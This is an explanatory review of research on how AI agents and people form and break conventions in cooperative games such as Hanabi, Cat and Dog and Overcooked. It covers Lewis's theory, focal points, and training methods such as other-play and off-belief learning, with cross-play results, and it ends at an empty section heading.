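# How AI agents and people form, break and renegotiate conventions with unfamiliar partners

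## The coordination problem and the games used to study it

A convention is a way of doing things that people follow because others follow it, even though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is calling a dog "dog". Conventions let strangers work together if they already share them. But strangers often bring different conventions to a task, or none at all, and then have to adopt one side's, create new ones or manage without. Computer scientists study this problem with artificial agents that learn to play cooperative games, while psychologists and linguists study it with people who talk to each other in the laboratory.

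Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, report a clear case of coordination failure. They trained twelve agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the players can score at most 25 points together. All twelve learned by the same method, in which the program controls both players and improves by trial and error. The agents differed only in the random starting point of training and in details of the neural network. An agent averaged 23.97 points with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.52 with one of the other eleven. Leaving out the worst of the twelve raised the second average only to 3.02, so one bad agent does not explain the drop.

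The agents played badly together because their conventions conflicted. One agent hinted at a particular colour when it wanted its partner to discard the first card in hand, while the partner took the same hint as a request to play the second card. Either convention would work if both players used it, and the rules favour neither. The drop in score is sometimes smaller. A published self-play agent that Hu and colleagues selected for its results with other agents still averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point.

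### What a convention is

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) begins with coordination problems. In these, two or more agents each choose an action, the outcome depends on all their choices, and more than one combination would suit everybody. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road face such a problem. If a safe pass is worth 1 to each driver and a collision 0, the payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's payoff first.

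| | Other driver keeps right | Other driver keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers going right and both going left are equilibria, because in either case neither driver could do better by changing course alone. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other. Each driver wants to do whatever the other will do.

A convention settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the version of Lewis's definition that later writers mostly discuss. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold:

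1. Everyone conforms. All drivers keep right.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions. Nobody gains from a crash.
4. Given that all the others conform, or all but one, everyone wants conformity to be complete.
5. A rival regularity exists that nobody could follow at the same time, and everyone would want complete conformity to the rival if nearly all followed that instead. Keeping left is the rival here.

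All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The fourth condition requires more than an equilibrium. Lewis imagined party guests who dress like the majority but enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. No guest regrets his own clothes, so the pattern is an equilibrium, but Lewis did not count it as a convention because some guests would like others to break it. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, though the alternative need not be exactly as good. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and it became customary for the original caller to ring back. The call would also have been restored if the person called, or the older of the two, had rung back, but this would have been slightly less convenient, since the original caller may still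 remember the number.

Precedent keeps a convention going. Past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and that expectation gives them a reason to conform. Two American drivers can rely on each other even if they have never seen the same cars, because both have seen American traffic. The Hanabi agents had no shared precedent, because each had a long record of successful play only with its own training partner.

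Lewis's account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a recent philosophical paper, but nearly every part of it has critics. Two of the objections reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matter for artificial agents. Tyler Burge described an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, so the arbitrariness must lie in the situation and not in what the participants think about it. On that view, we can say that neural networks have conventions without assuming that they have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and separately Cailin O'Connor, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees and depends partly on how likely a solution was to emerge. A signal that most agents would arrive at unprompted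 is less arbitrary than one that emerged by chance in a single training run.

Researchers use the word "convention" in at least three ways, which differ in who shares the convention and how long it lasts. In work on trained agents, it usually means an arbitrary solution to a game, such as using a particular colour hint to mean "discard". The convention is private if it works only among agents that trained or interacted together. In work on conversation, the word often means an agreement between two particular partners about what to call a thing. The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark named this a conceptual pact, which is temporary and open to renegotiation by the partners. In the third use, a convention belongs to a whole community and outlasts any pair of its members. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, keep "convention" for this third use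 and note that several related studies use the word for what Wang and colleagues call a pact.

Lewis's definition is broad enough for all of these. He counted a weekly meeting place known to two people, and even the rhythm that two rowers keep for a few minutes. But his definition leaves out obligation. Margaret Gilbert and others object that a community's conventions also concern how people ought to behave, as when guests feel that they should send a thank-you note although few still do. Lewis had anticipated such objections, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because a person who departs from one goes against other people's expectations and preferences as well as his own. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not part of the definition. The dispute affects how to interpret a breach. An agent that misreads a hint has only failed to coordinate, whereas a person who drops an agreed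 name may also seem uncooperative.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means having agents play together that were trained separately, or produced separately by a language model. Inter-seed cross-play tests agents from separate runs of the same method that differ only in their random starting point, or seed.

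Both scores come from the same quantity, the expected return, which is the total reward a team can expect from one game. Call the complete set of strategies from training run $A$ a joint policy, $\pi_A = (\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$, where $\pi_A^1$ is the strategy for the first seat and $\pi_A^2$ the strategy for the second. Each strategy gives the probability of every action, given what the player in that seat has seen and done so far. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, define the self-play return as

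$$J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_A) = J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

Here $t$ counts the time steps of a game that lasts $T$ steps, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the pair of actions the two players take. $R$ is the players' shared reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events in the game and any randomness in the players' choices.

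For cross-play, take a second joint policy $\pi_B$ from another run. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, give the two-player form, which for a fixed pair of joint policies is

$$J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right].$$

Each of the two training runs supplies the first player once and the second player once, and the pair's score is the mean of the two results. This averaging matters because the seats can differ, for instance in who moves first or who holds the information. Researchers then average over many pairs of runs to judge the training method rather than one particular pair.

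*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which self-play and cross-play scores differ. Robots that meet head-on must both swerve right or both swerve left. A safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0. Every training run settles on one side, so every self-play return is 1. If runs settle on either side equally often, two robots from different runs crash half the time, and the average cross-play return is one half, a problem that more self-play would not reveal.

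Zero-shot coordination is cooperation between partners who have had no earlier joint training or contact. Hu and colleagues asked what learning method several designers should all adopt if their agents will later meet in situations nobody can specify beforehand. The designers are allowed to agree on the method but not on the strategies it produces. Researchers dispute how much agreement is fair, and Treutlein and colleagues would let the designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. In this strict form of the problem, the partner's designer was also aiming at coordination with strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, an agent joins whatever team it finds, including one whose members work well only with each other. Many papers use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely for play with any new partner, human or artificial.

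The ban on contact applies only before the game, so players may still learn about each other while they play, and in some games they have to. High inter-seed cross-play is therefore only a minimum requirement. According to Chirra and colleagues, a method is unlikely to produce agents that work with strangers if agents from its own separate runs cannot work together, but success among those agents does not show that they will work with strangers.

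The definitions need a slight change for language-model agents, which can play from a written description of the game without training on it. Hayler and colleagues treat one generated program as the counterpart of one training run. When models choose their moves directly, self-play pairs a model with itself, using the same prompt except for the role, and cross-play pairs two different models. People can't play with copies of themselves, so the nearest human comparison is between a partner with a shared history and a new one.

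### The games

**Hanabi** is the game most studies of trained agents have used. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not his own. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. A player has three options on each turn:

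- Give a hint. This spends one of eight information tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays there, and a 5 also earns back a token. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, loses its third life, or finishes a last round after the deck runs out. Each successfully played card is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. Papers differ on how to score a game that ends with a third lost life. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, distinguish strict scoring, which sets the result to 0, from partial scoring, which keeps the points already earned. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of vision-language models, uses strict scoring, while Hu and colleagues let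 their human players keep their points. Scores from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same rule.

Conventions give hints meaning beyond their literal content. "These two cards are red" literally describes only colour, but the partner can also ask why the player gave that hint rather than another, or none. Tokens are too scarce to describe every card in full, so players benefit when a hint also means "play this card now" or "keep that one because no other copy remains". Some human players agree on written conventions before the game. Agents trained in self-play arrive at their own. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so agents from separate runs can easily attach opposite meanings to the same colour. The training method called other-play relies on this symmetry.

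**Cat and Dog** presents the coordination problem in two moves. In Hayler and colleagues' version, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal, or end the game and collect 1 point. Bob's guess earns the pair 10 points if right and loses them 10 if wrong. He can also decline to guess and collect half a point. If they have agreed on a code, using the bulb earns 10 points. But two codes work equally well, and if Bob is equally likely to use either, guessing from the bulb earns 0 on average. Removing the wall earns 5 points with any partner who guesses what he sees.

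In **Overcooked**, two cooks share a small grid kitchen, where they fetch onions, fill pots, pick up plates and deliver soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Both can see the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other, and the main difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers, because agents often fail simply because they meet situations that never arose in their training. Their new version limits how far each cook can see, adds ingredients, and picks a random recipe that only a cook near the recipe indicator can read. A team can lose points for delivering the wrong dish, so its total may fall below zero.

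**OvercookedV2** has three kinds of kitchen. The "grounded coordination" kitchens are a longer version of Cat and Dog. One cook sees the recipe and can either signal it by a private code, such as an ingredient left on a counter, or give up some reward to press a button that shows it to the other. The "test-time protocol formation" kitchens have no button. The cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, and they must use that feedback to work out a code during play. The "demo cook" kitchens have neither the button nor the feedback, so one cook has to show the recipe by starting to cook it, and the other has to infer it from what the first cook does.

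**Yōkai** is a cooperative card game in which players take turns looking at face-down cards and moving them to bring cards of the same colour together. Because the cards keep moving, each player has to track where a card went and what the partner knows about it. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a test for trained agents after the best methods came close to perfect inter-seed cross-play in Hanabi, which made it hard to compare them using that game. The versions in use have nine or sixteen cards and give players either perfect or imperfect memory.

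The **repeated tangram reference game** comes from the study of conversation. In a reference game, one player describes a target and the other picks it out from a set. Tangrams are abstract figures that suggest a bird or a kneeling man without clearly being either, so speakers have to invent descriptions. Because the same figures return round after round, researchers can watch a description shorten from "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". Wang and colleagues use the KTH Tangrams corpus of 42 English-language games as their human baseline. In these games, both players see the same board of 20 pieces, but only the describer sees which one is the target. A correct choice earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong choice loses two points and the round continues.

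In the tangram game, a convention saves words, while in the other games it makes communication possible. Two strangers who both speak English can succeed in the first tangram round by describing the figure at length, without having agreed on a name for it. In Cat and Dog, Bob learns nothing from a bulb unless the players have agreed on a code.

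## Theory: choosing among equally good conventions without contact

Suppose that two players who cannot communicate must each pick one of four identical objects on a table, and that each wins $12 if they pick the same one. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) imagine that each player takes advice from a different game theorist. Each adviser can label the objects A to D and analyse the game, but the other may label them in a different order, so "choose A" is useless advice. The advisers can only recommend picking at random, which gives the two players a one in four chance of winning. With four players, the chance that all of them match would be one in 64.

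Neither player has reasoned badly, because their payoffs, like those of the two drivers on the narrow road, favour no option over the others. In *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Goyal and Janssen (1996) consider a broader idea of rationality, in which each player works out the best plan for the pair and does their part in it. This is enough for them to coordinate when a single plan is best, but when several plans tie, each player may follow a different one.

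### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning one that stands out as the natural answer even though nobody arranged it. Econlib's short biography, *Thomas Schelling*, gives another example, in which two people win a reward if they name the same positive integer. Most say 1 because it is the smallest. Schelling's survey was informal, so it shows that focal points exist but gives little evidence of how reliable they are.

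Focal points depend on what the players have in common. Grand Central, for example, stands out only to people who know New York. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics define a focal point in two steps. They first identify the plans that an adviser could sensibly recommend. Such a plan treats indistinguishable options alike and indistinguishable players alike, and neither player wants to depart from it alone. Usually several plans qualify, so the players need a shared rule for choosing among them, which Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm. One example is "take the plan with the highest payoff for both of us", and another is "heads before tails". A focal point is a plan that the meta-norm singles out.

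If one of the four objects has a different shape from the rest, both players can choose it and win every time, even if they have never seen either shape before. They need only the meta-norm of choosing the plan with the highest expected payoff. If there are two objects of each shape, players who both rank the same shape higher can rule out two of the objects, but they must still pick at random between the two identical ones left, so they win half the time. Without a shared ranking, they win one time in four. Extra detail can also complicate the choice, since every feature that distinguishes some options adds plans that players must compare when they apply the meta-norm.

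### The lever game and other-play

Payoffs can also make an option stand out, even a worse one. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, matching on the tenth scores 0.9, and a mismatch scores nothing. If both players pick at random among the nine, they match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its payoff, so two players who both notice this can match on it every time and score 0.9.

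Agents trained by self-play never choose the lower-paying lever, because a pair that trains together can settle on one of the better levers and earn the full point. They then fail when paired with agents from other training runs. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics earlier worked out the same trade-off for the objects on the table. Suppose three objects are worth $12 each and the fourth is worth $x$ dollars. Players who pick at random among the three match one time in three, so they earn $4 on average. Both players should therefore take the fourth object whenever $x$ exceeds 4.

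Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. It relies on symmetries, which are relabellings of a game's actions, observations or states that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Self-play looks for the joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \pi^2)$ with the highest expected return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play looks instead for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right].$$

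$\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, $\phi$ is one of them drawn uniformly at random, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's strategy relabelled by $\phi$. The agent therefore trains for a partner whose strategy is equivalent but may use different labels.

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of reshuffling the nine levers that pay 1. If the plan is "both pull lever 3", a random reshuffle makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the plan scores 1/9 on average. No reshuffle moves the 0.9 lever, because swapping it with another would change the payoffs, so the plan "both pull the 0.9 lever" still scores 0.9.

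Relabelling only one player's strategy gives the same average result as relabelling each player's strategy independently, because relabelling both in the same way changes nothing. Independent relabelling matches the situation of two strangers who share no labels. In practice, the training program shows each player its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. Hanabi has 120 relabellings, one for each ordering of the five colours. A private code that gives red a special meaning fails under most of them, and agents trained this way did much better with separately trained partners than self-play agents did.

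### Cat and Dog: paying to avoid a code

In the lever game, players lose a tenth of a point by making the safe choice. They lose more in Cat and Dog, a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) in which Alice sees an animal and Bob has to name it. The average scores are as follows.

| What the players do | Both know they share a code | Either code equally likely |
|---|---|---|
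| Alice uses the bulb, Bob guesses from it | 10 | 0 |
| Alice uses the bulb, Bob declines to guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall, Bob names what he sees | 5 | 5 |

In cases between the two columns, Alice thinks that Bob shares her code with some probability $q$. Signalling is then worth $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$ if Bob guesses. This beats removing the wall only when $q$ is above 3/4, so a mild hunch that "light on" naturally means "cat" is not enough to justify signalling.

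The two codes are relabellings of each other, so the averaging in other-play rules out the bulb here as well. Off-belief learning reaches the same result differently. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had produced them, but assumes that both players will play well from now on. At the first level, the fixed policy is random play. A random Alice would switch the bulb on or off regardless of the animal, so Bob learns nothing from it. If she removes the wall, he sees the animal whatever her reasons were. In this grounded play, Bob infers from Alice's action only what the rules guarantee it shows.

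Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each of several methods and paired agents from different runs. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. Off-belief agents always removed the wall and scored 5. They also tested a cognitive hierarchy, an older model in which a player responds to a partner who reasons one step less. At its first level, Alice responds to a partner whose future moves are random too. She has no reason to give up points for information that Bob will not use, so she ends the game for 1 point. At higher levels, the agents switched directly to an arbitrary code.

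Grounded play removes a kind of convention that other-play leaves in place. In Hanabi, "a rank hint means play this card" and "a colour hint means play this card" can both serve as conventions. Agents trained with other-play consistently settled on rank, but adding a reward for colour hints early in training produced agents that used colour. Other-play does nothing to make the two kinds of agent compatible, because colour and rank hints differ under the rules and no symmetry of the game relabels one convention as the other.

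Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy from a given starting policy, but their proof covers only games in which players take turns. If both players choose at once in a single step, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play and could settle on either side of the road. One fix is to put the two moves into an artificial order and hide the first from the second player. But the result may depend on the order, so the players would have to agree on which order to use.

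### Using a failed first try

Strangers who will play many rounds need not accept a lower payoff for safety every time, because their past choices can distinguish options that have no shared labels. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) showed how players with identical preferences can use precedents as focal points in repeated coordination games. Their best-known case has three options that the players cannot tell apart by name. Both players choose at random, and if they match, they repeat the choice.

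Suppose instead that one player picks A and the other picks B. Each can now stay, switch to the partner's option, or switch to C, which neither has used. Their positions are symmetric, so reasoning that leads one player to a move should lead the other to the same kind of move. If both stay or both switch to the partner's option, they mismatch again. Only switching to C guarantees a match, and both can single it out because the first mismatch left it as the only unused option. The players therefore match in the first round one time in three and otherwise in the second, for an average of $\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 2 = 1\tfrac23$ rounds.

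With only two options, a mismatch leaves no unused option for both players to choose next. If both stay or both swap, they mismatch again, so each must flip a coin until they happen to match. This takes two rounds on average, and no number of rounds guarantees success. A third option makes coordination easier because after a mismatch both players can choose the one neither has used. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, worked out the best possible results for every number of options, assuming that play stops at the first match.

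| Number of options | Fewest rounds on average | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | no guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | no guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | 4 |

With an odd number of options, players are guaranteed to match if they move to unused options after every miss, because each miss uses up two options and eventually only one remains. With six or more options, players do better on average by ignoring the unused ones. After the first miss, each player flips a coin between their own first choice and their partner's, so they match with probability one half in every later round. The average number of rounds for $m$ options is $3 - 2/m$, which is below three however many options there are.

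These results assume that each player sees the other's choice and knows it was the same kind of choice as his own. In Hanabi or Overcooked, players can seldom tell so clearly from a failure what their partner intended.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that, for every number of options from two upwards except four, only one strategy achieves the fewest rounds on average, and they argue that rational players should therefore adopt it. Goyal and Janssen had been less hopeful, concluding that rational players are sure to coordinate only with three options, or with five if they care little enough about later rounds. However, Kuusisto and Rönnholm end the game at the first match, while Goyal and Janssen want the players to go on matching. With two options, players who have just matched on the left can keep matching by both staying there or by both switching sides every round, but one may stay while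 the other switches. With three options, this conflict between plans does not arise after a first-round match, because a player who wanted to switch would not know which of the two other options the partner would switch to.

Goyal and Janssen argue that even the seemingly obvious rule of sticking to what worked requires some prior agreement, because any finite record of play fits endlessly many patterns and players must agree on which one to continue. They cite the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argued against Lewis that a precedent gives a rational player a reason to conform only if the partner will conform too, and the partner is in the same position.

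Learning from experience does not remove the difficulty. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that players who update probabilities about each other's strategies will eventually predict each other correctly, roughly, provided that each initially gave some weight to the strategy the other really follows. But a player can give weight to only a tiny part of all possible strategies. A player who gives none to "my partner always goes right" may watch the partner go right indefinitely and still expect a change next time. Goyal and Janssen conclude that sensible starting beliefs are conventional, so some conventions must exist before rational players can create others. This is a strict standard. People do repeat what worked, and the argument is compatible with their sharing this habit. Goyal and Janssen deny only that the habit follows from rationality.

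### Label-free coordination and tie-breaking

The choice between repeating and switching came up again 25 years later as a flaw in other-play. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play is the best method for designers without shared labels. Treutlein and colleagues made this claim precise enough to test. In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen labels, trains a full team on it, and keeps only the agent for their own seat. The kept agents then play together in the original game, and the designers share the score. The label-free coordination problem is to find one learning algorithm that all designers should use.

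Other-play does not always solve the problem of choosing among equally good conventions. Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1, a mismatch loses 1, and each player sees the other's first pull. The first round can only be a coin flip, worth 0 on average. After a mismatch, the second round must be a coin flip too, but after a match, the players can both repeat or both switch. Either plan then earns a sure point. Since half of all games begin with a match, each plan is worth 1/2, the highest possible other-play score. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose a point instead, and the pair averages −1/2. An algorithm that produces the two plans equally often therefore averages 0 in cross-play, although every agent it produces is optimal under other-play.

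Averaging over symmetries cannot help here, because renaming the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch". Other-play prepares an agent for partners who follow a relabelled version of its own plan, but not for partners who follow a different plan that scores equally well.

Treutlein and colleagues fix this by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks the tied plans in a fixed way that does not depend on labels. One such function ranks a plan higher when a player's actions in the two rounds are more alike, so "repeat" comes first. For the general case, they used a neural network with fixed random weights to turn records of play into numbers. Each designer trains up to 32 agents with other-play and deploys the one with the highest number. They prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free problem, and in their two test games the method came close to the best possible cross-play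 score.

Treutlein and colleagues were nevertheless dissatisfied with this solution, because designers who agree on an arbitrary ranking have agreed on a convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. The best-scoring plans in their second test game are also hard to justify. One of the two players has an extra task in the last round, which makes the players distinguishable. The best plans under other-play specify which player changes levers after a mismatch while the other stays. The extra task gives no reason to pick either player as the one who moves, and two strangers who disagree about it will miss again. Flipping a coin would be more sensible, but an algorithm that solves the label-free problem will never learn to do that, because a coin flip scores lower than a plan that specifies who moves. They therefore proposed letting designers share only high-level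 ideas, though they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### What the arguments assume

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. This list is easy to write for Hanabi, but finding the symmetries of a large game with unfamiliar rules may take too much computation. The symmetries must also be exact. If one of the nine good levers had a payoff of 1.01 instead of 1, it would no longer be interchangeable with the others, and other-play would choose it. That choice works well if both players know the payoffs to two decimal places, but poorly if one of them has rounded.

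In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) relax the requirement that relabellings preserve the game's rules. They start from a set of successful self-play agents and search for relabellings that keep their scores high. In one example, two players can match on an action that gives a reward immediately or on another that gives the same reward one step later. The rules treat the two actions differently, so ordinary other-play finds no symmetry between them. Separately trained agents may still settle on either action, and the broader method learns a relabelling that swaps them.

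Choosing how many relabellings to include takes judgement. With none, other-play is the same as self-play. If the set included every possible reshuffling of strategies, good and bad, the agent would be preparing for a partner who plays at random. Muglich and colleagues aim for a set between these extremes, with relabellings that turn good strategies into other good ones. Their method still fails in the two-lever game, for the same reason as ordinary other-play.

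The second assumption is that the partner follows the same learning rule. Hu and colleagues show that if one player uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Against a self-play agent in the lever game, however, the 0.9 lever earns nothing, and an agent trained for such partners would choose among the other nine. The 0.9 lever can still be the better choice when only a small share of partners pull it. If a share $s$ of possible partners pull it and the rest pull one of the nine at random, it earns $0.9s$ on average and any other lever earns $(1-s)/9$, so it is better as soon as $s$ exceeds about 11 percent. When whole plans are tied, a larger share of partners must make the same choice. In the two-lever game, a player should repeat after a match only if the partner is more likely to repeat than to switch, and other-play gives no reason to expect that.

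Finally, the theory leaves out cultural cues because Hu and colleagues wanted to study what players can achieve from the structure of a game alone. People usually have more information than that. If the ten levers were numbered 1 to 10, and lever 1 were among those that pay a full point, many people might pull it for the same reason that they name the smallest integer. An agent should also pull lever 1 if people are more than 0.9 times as likely to pull it as to pull the 0.9 lever. Those probabilities have to come from observing people, because they cannot be worked out from the payoffs.

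Two cues can also favor different choices. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics assume for most of their analysis that players look at payoffs first and use labels only to break ties, but they do not derive that order from more basic assumptions. Hayler and colleagues built a game in which players can coordinate on either a cue in the wording or the structure of the game, and found that language-model agents did not choose consistently between them. Two players can notice both cues and still fail to coordinate because they follow different ones.

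## Training experiments: why self-play agents fail with new partners, and what reduces the failure

Agents develop private conventions from small accidents early in self-play, as the game Cat and Dog shows. The networks that play Alice and Bob start with random numbers, so their choices are nearly random but slightly uneven. Suppose Alice happens to switch the bulb on for 52 percent of cats and 48 percent of dogs. A lit bulb then means a cat 52 percent of the time, so Bob gains 0.4 points on average by answering "cat" and loses 0.4 by answering "dog". Training therefore makes him slightly more likely to answer "cat" when the bulb is lit.

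Once Bob answers "cat" to a lit bulb and "dog" to a dark one 60 percent of the time, an Alice who sees a cat gains 2 points on average by switching the bulb on and loses 2 by leaving it off. Her habit becomes stronger, which makes the bulb a better guide for Bob, and his answers become more consistent. In the end the pair earns 10 points in every game. If the first percentages had been the other way round, the same process would have produced the opposite code.

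Nothing in training corrects the choice. Both codes earn the maximum score, and Bob never meets an Alice who uses the other one, so more practice only reinforces the pair's own code. In larger games, conventions also build on each other. In Hanabi, for example, Hu and colleagues note that if a hint means "play this card", a player can leave the card unplayed to signal that something else is more urgent. Two training runs that produce different early conventions may therefore also differ in many later ones.

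### Overfitting and conflicting conventions

This failure resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Here the agent fits its training partner too closely. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested chains of agents in which level 1 learns to play with a random partner, level 2 learns to play with level 1, and so on up to level 5. When they trained the levels one after another, each agent practised with a partner that no longer changed. The level 5 agent lost all three lives in 0.4 percent of games with the level 4 agent from its own chain, but in about 20 percent of games with level 4 agents from other chains, although the 20 percent estimate was very uncertain. When they trained all the levels at once, so that every partner kept changing, the level 5 agent lost all three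 lives in only 0.6 percent of games with level 4 agents from other chains.

In more than 90 percent of the lost games, the agent had assigned a positive value to the play that lost the last life and negative values to the safe alternatives. Cui and colleagues conclude that the agent was in situations it had not encountered in training, where its value estimates were unreliable.

More varied practice usually fixes overfitting, because there is a right answer to learn. Gessler and colleagues built a variant of Cat and Dog, the Button Game, where this holds. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each pair had settled on particular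 buttons and Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob who had trained with a randomly acting Alice scored perfectly with all of these unfamiliar partners.

In the original Cat and Dog, Bob could not learn a single correct reading of the bulb even by practicing with every possible Alice, because the two codes contradict each other. At best, he could learn to distrust the bulb or to work out during play which code his partner uses. Cross-play scores combine these two problems, and a method may solve one without solving the other.

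### How far scores fall

Overcooked became a standard test of this failure after Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced it in 2019. To study whether agents need to learn about people to coordinate with them, they trained some agents by self-play and others to respond to a model of human play built from recorded games. Gessler and colleagues later tried the published agents in the simplest kitchen and found that they could still fail with a human partner. If the person left plates on several counters, for example, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

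As in the Button Game, most of the failure in the original game came from agents meeting states they had not seen in training. Gessler and colleagues collected states from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further self-play. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, but they started from kitchen arrangements that other agents had produced. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, compared with an earlier self-play average of 199. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score rose from 59 to 140.

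The same treatment helped much less in OvercookedV2. Gessler and colleagues also tested other-play and fictitious co-play, which trains one agent with a pool of self-play agents. The table gives average self-play scores, followed by inter-seed cross-play scores, for the four kitchens where the cooks do not have to invent a code during play.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starting states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
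|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Self-play agents fail differently in the two kinds of kitchen. In the grounded coordination kitchens, they use private signals, and training from varied starting states cannot make one agent's signals match another's. In the demo cook kitchens, an agent that pays attention to its partner can coordinate without such signals. Varied starting states helped most in the simple version of these kitchens, where cross-play scores tripled.

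Chirra and colleagues report that in two-player Hanabi, ordinary self-play agents average 24.53 points when paired with themselves, 15.63 with agents trained the same way from different random seeds, and 3.96 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions used by human players. A game counts as zero if the team loses its third life.

How far scores drop when agents trained from different seeds play together depends heavily on details of training. Ordinary self-play agents scored about 24 with themselves in both the study that introduced other-play and the one by Muglich and colleagues, but their cross-play scores were 2.52 in the first and 4.02 in the second. A remedy's effect is therefore easiest to judge against the baseline from the same study.

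### Off-belief learning, level by level

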